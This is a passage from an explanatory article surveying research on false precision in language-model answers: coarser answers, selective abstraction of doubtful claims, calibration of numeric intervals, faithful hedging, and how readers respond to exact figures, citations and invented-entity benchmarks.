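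Gemma's results were mixed. After fine-tuning, its dates had about half the utility of dates cut to the year. On places, its accuracy rose by less than 2 points and its utility fell from 0.19 to 0.17, a difference that could be due to chance. A plain instruction to give a broader answer when unsure of the details worked better on places, with a utility of 0.33. On kinds of GRANOLA-EQ questions left out of the training, fine-tuning raised Gemma's accuracy from 25% to 36%, but it also made the model answer questions it had previously declined. The original Gemma won more comparisons under a rule that ranks a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above an error. In 916 of its 1,103 wins, it had abstained and the fine-tuned version had given a wrong answer. Ellinger and Groh suggest that the 16-in-20 rule may have encouraged this, but they didn't retrain with a stricter one.

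Agreement among sampled answers can help remove false details, but not those that all the samples share. Before fine-tuning, Gemma said that the film director David Lean died on 20 April 1991. The true date was 16 April. All 20 sampled answers agreed on the month, and the fine-tuned model answered "April 1991", which is right. Gemma originally gave the chemist Harold Urey's birth date as 29 January 1898, when the true date was 29 April 1893. All 20 samples agreed on 1898, so the fine-tuned model dropped the day and month but kept the false year.

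The case for coarser answers also depends on how heavily errors are penalized. When Ellinger and Groh scored errors as 0 instead of −1, Qwen scored slightly lower on dates after fine-tuning than before, and all four models scored lower on places. Ordinary benchmarks create the same incentive to guess by not penalizing errors.

### One detail in a long answer

A biography or report can contain dozens of claims, and a model may have high confidence in most of them. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, propose making only the doubtful claims vaguer, which they call selective abstraction. Refusing to write the text, or deleting every sentence with a doubtful detail, would also remove high-confidence information.

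Their example of an error it might prevent comes from the launch of Google's chatbot Bard in February 2023. In a demonstration, Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, but other instruments had done so nearly two decades earlier. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost roughly $100 billion in market value amid the coverage. Saying only that the telescope had taken pictures of such planets would have been true and still informative. However, the repair would work only if Bard's confidence in the word "first" was low, and nobody has reported that it was.

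The method works on a finished draft:

1. The model writes its answer as usual.
2. It splits the answer into short claims that each state one fact.
3. It rates its confidence in every claim.
4. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions, ending with no claim at all, and rates those too.
5. The software picks the most specific version above the threshold.
6. The model joins the selected claims into a readable text.

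Suppose a draft biography of Amelia Earhart gives her full date of birth, and the confidence threshold is 85%. With invented percentages, the model might be 60% confident in "born on July 24, 1897", 80% in "born in July 1897" and 92% in "born in 1897". The revised text would then give only the year. If the model had been 90% confident in the full date, the revision would have kept it.

Goren and colleagues measure what a text loses in this process by estimating how far each claim narrows down the possibilities. Wikidata lists about 12.35 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. The information in "born in London" is 1 − ln(20,313)/ln(12,352,844), or about 0.39, and the same formula gives about 0.28 for "born in England". Replacing London with England therefore keeps roughly 70% of the claim's information, whereas deleting the claim keeps none.

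The researchers tested selective abstraction on five models, using requests for biographies and open-ended questions from 38 subject areas. An automated agent checked each claim against Wikipedia. Raising the confidence threshold makes a text more reliable but less informative, so they plotted the error rate against the share of information kept and measured the area under the curve. A smaller area means fewer errors for the same amount of information. Compared with deleting doubtful claims, selective abstraction reduced the area by an average of 20.68% for biographies and 13.24% for the open-ended questions. The largest reduction was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. These percentages are relative reductions in the area, not increases in the number of correct claims.

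Working claim by claim matters more than writing out a series of vaguer versions. Goren and colleagues found that the full method was only 7% to 8% better on average than having the models freely rewrite each doubtful claim, and for one model on biographies it was no better. A simple instruction to match the level of detail to the model's certainty did much worse, with an error rate about 12 percentage points higher on biographies and 10 points higher on the open-ended questions when the same amount of information was kept.

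The whole procedure relies on the model's stated confidence, so a false claim that the model rates at 95% passes through unchanged. Goren and colleagues found that this rating worked better for their purpose than measures based on the model's internal probabilities, but they warn readers not to treat an abstracted text as a verified one.

Huang and colleagues' software makes a simpler choice. It keeps each claim, replaces it with one coarser version, or leaves it out. It chooses by scoring how well the available evidence supports each version, whereas Goren and colleagues have the model rate its own confidence. Scoring against evidence suits systems that retrieve documents, as in Huang and colleagues' example of the Geneva agreement.

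They ran it on GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 questions in LongFact, a benchmark for long factual answers. Their score gives 1 point for a supported claim in its original form, 0.6 for a supported coarser version, 0 for an omitted claim and −1 for an unsupported claim.

| Treatment of the 11,705 claims | Claims kept | Share of kept claims supported | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the draft as it is | 11,705 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
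| Withhold doubtful answers entirely | 7,365 | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Keep, coarsen or delete, preset thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 0.852 |
| Keep, coarsen or delete, tuned thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.913 |

Tuning here means choosing the thresholds on separate questions to get the highest score while keeping unsupported claims below a set limit. The tuned version scores 0.913, only slightly better than the 0.902 for simple deletion, because it rarely makes claims coarser. The published totals imply that it coarsened only about 260 claims, kept about 10,800 unchanged and deleted the rest. With the preset thresholds, the method coarsened about 2,100 claims. Most of these were already sound, and making them needlessly vague cancelled nearly all the gain from removing errors.

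Huang and colleagues also calculated that a selector with perfect knowledge of the evidence would find a supported coarser version for about 250 of the roughly 900 unsupported claims, or 28%. This is far below the 59% of Ministral's wrong dates that contained the right year. The software proposed only one coarser version per claim, so more attempts might have found more supported ones. Still, excess detail seems to account for a much larger share of errors in dates, which have natural levels of detail, than in general prose.

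### Whether vagueness flatters a weak model

If coarse answers count as correct, a developer could make a poor model look reliable by making it vague. For example, LFM2.5, the smallest of the four models Ellinger and Groh tested, was 87.1% accurate when its dates were cut back to the century, above the best figure for any of the others. But its utility was 0.03, barely better than giving no answer.

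Coarse answers are also easier to guess. Yona's team give the example of a person with a Russian-sounding name. Even if the name never appeared in its training data, a model can guess that the person was born in Russia and will often be right, but it is unlikely to guess the city correctly. A correct coarse answer is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct exact one.

As an extreme case, Ellinger and Groh compared their models with stock replies, such as "an author" when asked who wrote a book. They ranked correct answers above abstentions, and abstentions above errors. Under this ranking, the stock replies won more comparisons than they lost against every model, fine-tuned or not. A ranking that puts any true statement above any false one will favour nearly empty statements.

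Scoring informativeness along with accuracy removes most of this advantage, but someone has to decide how much value an answer loses when it gives less detail. Ellinger and Groh value a correct year at 54% of a correct day. Huang and colleagues value every coarser claim at 60% of the original, whatever it leaves out. Neither figure fits every reader. The year may be as good as the day for a historian putting events in order, but it is useless to someone completing a form that asks for a date of birth. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that their score doesn't account for such differences.

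Despite this objection, a model that has learned only the year of an event still misleads the reader by adding a day, even if the reader wanted one. But the objection does show that vagueness alone doesn't make an answer trustworthy. "The 1890s" may also be a guess, and in Urey's case the model's answers were consistent and imprecise but wrong. The reader has to compare the amount of detail with what the model is likely to have learned about that subject.

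### Figures without a range

A date can be given to the year, month or day, but most other quantities have no such standard levels of precision. A model has to state a range to show the precision of its estimate of a population or a price. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to forecast the population of Montreal in 2027. It gave about 4.76 million for the metropolitan area, with a plausible range of 4.52 to 4.96 million. Without that range, a reader might take the forecast to be accurate to the nearest 10,000.

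Researchers can test a model's ranges by asking for them at a set confidence level. If a model gives 95% intervals for 100 quantities, about 95 of the intervals should contain the true value. The share that do is called the coverage. Low coverage means the intervals are too narrow, in the wrong place, or both.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for 95% intervals on 400 statistics about personality, health and jobs. One question asked what percentage of people in Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. They calculated the true values from raw survey data and chose figures that don't appear directly in published sources, so the models had to estimate them. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6% and its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 9.5%.

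Letting the models reason for longer made their intervals somewhat wider but didn't reliably improve coverage. Some estimates were also biased in one direction. On questions from an American health survey, the models' median estimate was 18%, while the true median was 40.3%. When an estimate is too low and the interval around it is narrow, the interval will miss the true value however carefully the model phrases its answer.

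Asking for more confidence may not produce a wider interval. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) used Fermi questions, which call for an estimate to the nearest power of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10 trillion). In their test, FermiEval, they asked small commercial models for intervals at several confidence levels. The 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time on average. For GPT-4o-mini, the level requested made almost no difference to how often the interval contained the answer, which was 63% of the time for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%.

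The same model did better when the researchers built the intervals from the probabilities it assigned to different powers of ten, including the most likely ones first until their combined probability reached the requested level. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90%. GPT-4o-mini therefore had information about its uncertainty that its written intervals left out. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model generates a written interval from only a slice of the plausible values, as if that slice were the whole range. That would explain why the coverage of written intervals stops rising, but it remains a hypothesis.

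These were small models from 2024 and 2025, and larger ones can do better, depending on the task. Qin and Andriushchenko gave eleven models 1,000 forecasting questions about events after their training data ended, along with a searchable archive of news articles. The models' 90% intervals contained the outcome from 61.5% of the time for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The type of question matters at least as much as the model. With background information but no search, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 65% to 73% on these forecasts, compared with 42.6% on Hobor and colleagues' statistics, where the target coverage was higher. Most models also did worse on larger numbers, covering more than 80% of values between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000.

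When the request didn't mention a confidence level, the intervals' coverage fell from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Few people who ask a chatbot for an estimate will name a confidence level, so a range that a model offers unprompted is probably less reliable than these tests of 90% intervals suggest.

Coverage has the same weakness as accuracy, since a model could achieve 100% by giving infinitely wide intervals. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore also use an interval score, in which lower is better. It adds the width of the interval to a penalty for missing the true value, which for a 90% interval is 20 times the distance by which it missed. If the true value is 125, an interval of 100 to 120 scores 20 + 20 × 5 = 120, and an interval of 90 to 130 scores only its width, 40. An interval of 0 to 1,000 would score 1,000, so a model can't get a good score just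 by widening its intervals. In practice, they apply the score to logarithms so that large quantities don't dominate.

An interval can miss the true value because the estimate is bad or because the range around a good estimate is too narrow. Only the second is false precision in the strict sense, and *CausalDS* (2026) suggests that it can be the main problem. In that test, models analyse data to estimate the effect of one thing on another, with a 95% interval. The intervals from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra covered the true effect 46% of the time. Across all the models, 72% of the intervals that missed had a centre and an estimate within 25% of the true value but were too short. The models also did not widen their intervals enough as the data got worse, and coverage fell from 79% with clean data to 29% with the most badly measured data.

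If a model's intervals are consistently too narrow, a researcher can widen them by a measured amount, usually with conformal prediction. In Epstein and colleagues' version, the researcher collects questions with known answers and records how far each true value lies outside the model's interval. If the value is inside, the researcher records its distance from the nearer end as a negative number. With 99 questions and a target of 90%, the researcher sorts the distances from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. Extending both ends of every new interval by that distance gives coverage of at least 90% on average, however poor the original intervals were. Coverage after the correction came close to the target in both FermiEval and Hobor and colleagues' study.

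The corrected intervals can be very wide. Hobor and colleagues report that theirs had to grow by a factor of 2 to 5. Their formula widens them even more, because it extends the interval by 2 to 5 times its original width on each side of the estimate. Even with a factor of 2, a range of 30% to 40% around an estimate of 35% would become 15% to 55%.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many new questions, and only if they resemble the old ones. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 questions with known answers for each combination of model and subject. A company that asks a model for thousands of similar estimates can collect that many, but a person who wants one figure about one town usually can't.

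## What confident wording says about accuracy, and how readers take it

Most chatbot answers come without a range or a percentage, so readers judge them by how sure they sound. But without special instructions or training, most models that researchers have tested sound sure of nearly everything, so their tone is a poor guide to which answers are well grounded.

### Tone and internal confidence

In 2024, Gal Yona and colleagues proposed a measure of how well a model's wording matches its internal confidence, and tried it on proprietary models using two sets of short questions. In *MetaFaith* (2025), Liu, Yona and colleagues applied it much more widely, to 16 models and ten data sets, including trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

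The measure breaks an answer into separate claims. "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" contains two, and the wording is less decisive about the second. A judging model rates the decisiveness of each claim from 0 to 1. The original model's internal confidence is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that support the claim. The faithfulness of the answer is then

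F = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Suppose a chatbot says without hedging that the Ostrey Mills library opened on 12 May 1927, but only 2 of its 20 other answers support that date. Its decisiveness is 1 and its internal confidence is 0.1, so F is 0.1. If it had hedged enough to lower its decisiveness to 0.2, F would be 0.9. The calculation doesn't use the true opening date, so a model that gives the same false date every time is perfectly faithful if it sounds certain.

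To control for how many easy and hard questions each model faces, the researchers sorted the answers into ten bands of internal confidence and gave each band equal weight. A model that always sounds completely sure scores about 0.5, because it does well in the top bands and badly in the bottom ones. Most of the 16 models scored near or below that. Without any instruction about uncertainty, their averages ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. They often used no hedging words, and their average decisiveness stayed near 1 even when their internal confidence was very low.

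Telling the models to express uncertainty raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best instruction for each data set, and the exact wording made little difference. Those scores are still poor. A model that gave every answer in the same half-sure tone would score about 0.75 by the same formula, even though readers could not tell from its tone which answers it favoured.

A correlation is a better test of whether tone and internal confidence rise and fall together. Liu and colleagues correlated average decisiveness with average confidence across data sets, and for 14 of the 16 models the result was between −0.22 and 0.23. The clearest exception was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.65, while the post-trained version of the same model scored −0.09. The other base model in the study, from the Qwen family, reached only 0.14, so the difference between the Llama versions is weak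 evidence that post-training breaks the link.

These results depend on a model's approximate ratings of decisiveness, which correlated with human ratings at about 0.67 and 0.68 in two checks. Ratings made with the 2024 study's scoring instructions correlated at only 0.21 in the first check, so the newer results deserve more weight.

Calibrating a model so that its confidence matches its accuracy doesn't necessarily make its wording reflect that confidence. Liu's team tried three established calibration methods. One had mixed effects, and the other two made the wording far less faithful to the model's confidence. On PopQA, a set of trivia questions, those two methods lowered GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness score from 0.57 to 0.21 and 0.13.

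MetaFaith proposes a remedy of the same name, which replaces a simple instruction to express uncertainty with a longer set of instructions telling the model to reflect on how confident it is and to show that in its answer. This improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from the simple instruction 83% of the time. However, someone has to supply the instructions, and few users will.

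### Why an unvarying tone is no cue

A cue helps readers spot false answers only if it appears at different rates in true and false answers. If a model words 98% of both its true and its false answers confidently, a confident answer is exactly as likely to be false as any other answer.

In a March 2025 test, journalists at the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, report that ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Even if every hedged answer was wrong, 64% of the unhedged answers were wrong too (59.5 of the 92.5 in every hundred responses). A reader who trusted only the unhedged answers would therefore have been misled almost as often as one who trusted them all.

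Differences in how confidently a model words its answers may not mean the same thing from one model to the next. Ulmer's team examined how five commercial models used words that strengthen a claim, such as "certainly", and words that weaken it, such as "maybe". In some cases the wording matched the correctness of the answers perfectly, and in others the models worded worse answers more confidently. The subject and the conversation so far also strongly affected which words the models used.

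The popular claim that models use confident words 34% more often when they are wrong is no use as evidence in that form, because it leaves out the models, the questions and the list of confident words. Ulmer and colleagues' results also make it unlikely that one figure could hold for all models. Even if the figure were right, confident wording would be a weak sign of error. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers are false, and that confident words appear in 50% of the true answers and 67% of the false ones, a rate 34% higher. About 40 true and 13 false answers would then contain confident words, so an answer containing them would have a 25% chance of being false, compared with 20% for answers overall.

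### Training a model to hedge when it is unsure

If the problem is that models don't express the confidence they have, developers could train them to do so. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to attach a confidence score to every sentence it writes, then had another model turn the scores into hedges.

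In the first stage, the model writes several answers to a question, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce answers like those with higher rewards. The reward is higher the closer an answer's confidence scores are to the model's internal confidence. Correctness, calibration and the right format also increase the reward.

The new element is a test of self-assessment. After writing an answer, the model predicts what share of its sentences have a score that matches its internal confidence. The researchers compare the prediction with the actual share:

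Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If three of four scores match, Z is 1 when the model predicts 75% and 0.75 when it predicts 25%. When an answer's scores are more faithful than its group's average, training multiplies that advantage by 1 + Z, so it most strongly reinforces faithful answers with accurate self-assessments.

The researchers trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested on ten data sets. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means greater faithfulness.

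| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With self-assessment | After rewriting into words | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 31% → 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 55% → 57% |

For comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.61, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even though all three had MetaFaith instructions. The much smaller trained models matched their wording to their confidence better, but they were less accurate. The trained Llama still got 59% of questions wrong, compared with 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

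The size of Llama's gain is uncertain because the scores before and after training may come from different versions of the faithfulness measure. Liu and colleagues say they used a revised version because the original is sensitive to how a model's confidence is distributed. But Llama's ten scores before training are identical to those in the 2025 study, which used the original version.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained stated confidence instead of tone. Their model ends each answer with a confidence p between 0 and 1. It earns 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If its real chance of being right is q, its expected reward is

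q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

which is highest when p equals q. A model with a 40% chance of being right expects 0.16 if it reports 40%, and −0.09 if it reports 90%. Unlike the accuracy scores that reward guessing, this rule makes an honest report the best strategy.

Training with it raised accuracy only from 34.5% to 35.8%, but cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.383 to 0.049. Guo and colleagues call a wrong answer strongly overconfident if the model's confidence in it is above 70%. Such answers made up 88.6% of the model's errors before training and 3.9% afterwards.

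They also trained a model to insert a warning marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. Under those rewards, the model scores highest on average by inserting the marker when its chance of being right is below about 57%. Across six data sets, the share of wrong answers that contained the marker rose from 38% to 59%.

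Both methods show that models have information about their own uncertainty that their ordinary wording leaves out. They don't show that the chatbots people use have had such training. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer are also harder to test, since they can express doubt at many points. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, note that earlier methods of measuring how faithfully wording reflects a model's uncertainty don't work on such text.

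### What people infer from an exact number

Detail can make a sentence sound confident even without a word such as "certainly". In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners infer more from a remark than its literal meaning. They assume that the speaker is cooperating and so follows certain norms. Two of the norms matter for exact numbers. Speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more, and they should not assert anything without adequate evidence.

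Suppose a librarian tells a visitor that the library opened with 3,412 books. Without either of them mentioning confidence, the visitor can reason that a record probably exists, because a cooperative person wouldn't give that figure without one. If the librarian had said "about 3,500", the visitor would have taken it as an estimate.

Research on language supports this account. Ulmer and colleagues summarise findings that people treat multiples of five as round and usually understand them as approximate. Calling 52 "50" is normally acceptable, but calling 50 "52" can seem misleading. Speakers also round when they don't know the exact value, which signals that listeners shouldn't rely too heavily on the number.

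Listeners use precision to judge the speaker as well as the number. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) found that people take more precise estimates as a sign of greater confidence, and that this affects whom they choose as an adviser. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) traced the influence of precise numbers to Grice's conversational norms and found that it depends on listeners assuming the speaker is cooperative.

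Readers may infer that an exact figure comes from a record. With a language model, that inference can fail even though nobody intends to deceive. A model can write "3,412" whether or not its training text contained the count, and nothing makes it give a rounder figure when it has less information. The figure's exactness therefore doesn't show that a record exists.

People also have reasons to be careful that don't apply to a chatbot in the same way. Ulmer's team cite studies in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost more credibility than speakers who had hedged when they proved wrong. A librarian who invents a figure risks embarrassment in front of people she will meet again. A chatbot loses credibility with a user only if the user checks its answer and remembers the result.

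Listeners normally protect themselves by asking whether the source is reliable and whether the claim is plausible. But people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, so judging plausibility helps little when the fact is obscure. Someone who asks when a small-town library opened will find 1927 as plausible as 1931.

### How far readers' belief follows accuracy

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how readers interpret a model's wording. They asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that an answer was right after reading only the answer and the model's explanation. Some saw multiple-choice questions, many at university level, with answers from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions with answers from a version of GPT-4o.

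The researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of the models' internal confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants couldn't see this confidence. For the multiple-choice questions in particular, participants believed the answers far more often than the accuracy justified.

Overestimating accuracy would matter less if readers still believed right answers more than wrong ones. Steyvers's team tested whether they did using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

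| Model and questions | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of readers' belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, but very little of that reached the readers through the explanations.

In a second experiment, the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' belief in the answers rose strongly with the stated certainty. Belief also rose with each step up in length. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and a phrase about certainty, in about 9 words. Longer explanations did not make readers better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUC of 0.54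 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest version.

A long explanation of a false answer can therefore make it more convincing without helping the reader spot the error. Added dates and figures may have the same effect, since they make an answer longer as well as more exact, but the experiment varied length and how certain the wording was, and did not test precision separately.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings from the second experiment where it did, such as those for "I am not sure" on answers with low internal confidence. In this subset, readers' belief in the model's answers was closer to its true accuracy, and they separated right answers from wrong ones better than readers of the ordinary explanations had. But the matched wording did not improve participants' own answers.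 Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer once they doubted the model's, and participants chose the same answer as the model in 82% of all multiple-choice responses.

These models date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones are more accurate. The findings about readers may last longer because they concern how people interpret language. Even faithful hedges would convey likelihood imprecisely. In studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance. They also took it to mean a higher chance when it referred to deafness than to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Readers may therefore interpret the same hedge differently in a medical answer than in one about a local library.

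### Citations and explanations

A citation looks like a better reason for trust than a confident tone, because the reader can look up the source. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers respond to the source or only to the presence of a citation. They invited 303 people to each ask a chatbot based on GPT-4 ten questions on any topic and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

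Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, none of which were used to produce it. In one version, the researchers ran each answer through a search engine and attached the top results. In the other, they attached randomly chosen links from other participants' questions, so an answer about the Moon might cite a page about cooking.

On a ten-point scale, average trust was 7.73 without a citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. Ding and colleagues estimate that a citation added 0.39 points and that randomness took away 0.27, so an irrelevant citation raised trust by only about 0.13 points. An effect that small matters little in practice, although they write in their abstract that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random".

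In the same study, participants could see where a citation led by hovering over it, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, but they may have checked because they already doubted it. When the citation turned out to be random, their trust in the chatbot's later answers did not drop significantly, though they would probably have lost trust in a person who cited irrelevant sources.

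The study measured trust but not accuracy, so it can't show how often citations led people to believe something false. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured this directly for explanations in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

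Of five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answers. The others saw the answers with either the model's written-out reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

| Material shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
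| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

According to the abstract, reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and only two-sided explanations improve people's judgment. But in the table, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. They judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same share as people who saw arguments on both sides.

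People accepted wrong answers most often when shown one-sided arguments (58.0%) and least often when shown two-sided arguments (46.9%). But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so these rates differ from the 54.2% baseline by only about four and seven judgments, which could easily be chance. The safest reading is that none of the explanations protected people well, since even with arguments on both sides they accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

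Participants were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. Palod and colleagues asked them whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes most often (83% of the time) for the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards without access to how the first model had reached its answer. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers that came with it, although half of all the answers in the test were wrong.

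### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published standards for how their models should express certainty. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when relevant, and to avoid expressing a belief with more or less confidence than it has. The second request is close to the faithfulness that Yona and Liu measure. The constitution also asks Claude to be calibrated, so that its confidence follows the evidence.

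The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Guo's team ordered their four rewards the same way, with a warning marker in place of a hedge. The ranking discourages bluffing, and it also discourages needless hedging, because a model that hedged everything would never give the best kind of answer.

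Both documents describe what the companies want from their models. Tests are needed to check whether a model behaves that way. In one that Liu and colleagues ran in 2026, GPT-5 scored only 0.61 for faithful wording, even with instructions designed to raise its score.

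## Specific answers to questions that have no answer

A reader who knows that a question has no correct specific answer can reject any specific reply without knowing anything else about the subject. This is in principle the strongest of the three cues, because suspiciously fine detail only makes an error more likely.

A question can lack an answer in several ways:

- The subject is invented. Nobody can say when the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human" began, because there is no such conference.
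- The premise is false. "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" assumes that some leopards have wings.
- Nobody recorded the fact. A town may know the day its library opened but not how many people came in before noon.
- The event is in the future. Nobody can yet give the exact number of books that the library will lend in 2035.
- The question omits something it needs. A vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight.

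An answer about an invented subject, or one that accepts a false premise, can't be true. In the other cases, a specific answer can be right by luck. If a chatbot tells the dog's owner to give 30 mg and the dog happens to weigh 6 kg, the dose is correct, but the chatbot had no grounds for it. For a question about the future, an estimate with an honest range is a reasonable reply, but an exact figure isn't.

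The leopard and dog examples come from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test that also includes questions of opinion and questions whose answers have changed since the model was trained.

### Plausible names for things that do not exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains over 60,000 names for things that don't exist, far more than the 3,000 questions about invented subjects in SyntHal. To make a technical term, the software joins parts of real words and puts the result into a real phrase. For example, it combines "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then swaps that for "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to make "entermolecule chemistry". To name an event, place or creative work, it combines a common pattern, such as "Battle for", with a rarer phrase from the same category, such as "Wagner". It then searches more than 2.3 trillion tokens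 of text and discards any name that appears there.

The researchers asked 21 models about these names. Some questions left open whether X existed ("Is there anything called X?"), and others were worded as if it did ("When was X first introduced?"). The researchers used another model to judge whether each reply abstained, and counted every reply that didn't as a hallucination. Across six widely used open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the hallucination rate was 16.2% when the researchers asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% when they asked what the name meant. Averages for individual models ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

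The table gives the rates for selected models on a subset of about 1,000 invented events, places and works.

| Model | Does it exist? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.4% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.0% | 16.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.5% | 10.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.0% | 33.4% | 43.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 4.7% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning effort | 3.9% | 38.0% | 67.5% |
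| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 33.3% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 77.3% | 85.2% |

GPT-OSS seldom claimed that invented events existed, but at low reasoning effort it gave dates for more than half of them. A model can therefore invent an answer when a question assumes its subject is real, even if it would have rejected the subject when asked about it directly.

Larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen3 family, the rate for dates fell from 32.1% with 1.7 billion parameters to 10.0% with 14 billion, then rose to 33.4% with 32 billion. Specialised training gave mixed results too. A medical version of Gemma 3 answered 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general version. A legal version of Mistral answered 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general version.

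Jung and Gonen also conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models, but their evidence for this is weaker. The reasoning models they tested differ from the others in ways besides reasoning, and Gemma 3, which is not a reasoning model, hallucinated more than any of them. Raising GPT-OSS's reasoning effort from low to medium also lowered its hallucination rate, although the figures leave out attempts in which it ran out of space before answering.

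Counting every reply that doesn't abstain as a hallucination is also slightly too strict. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a reply that explains the phrase as a skin reaction to the drug is reasonable. This objection doesn't apply to a reply that gives a date for the Battle for Wagner.

Even a model that abstains can add false details. The researchers read 64 abstentions and found that 23 included specific claims about related subjects. Of those 23, 11 contained false or invented information.

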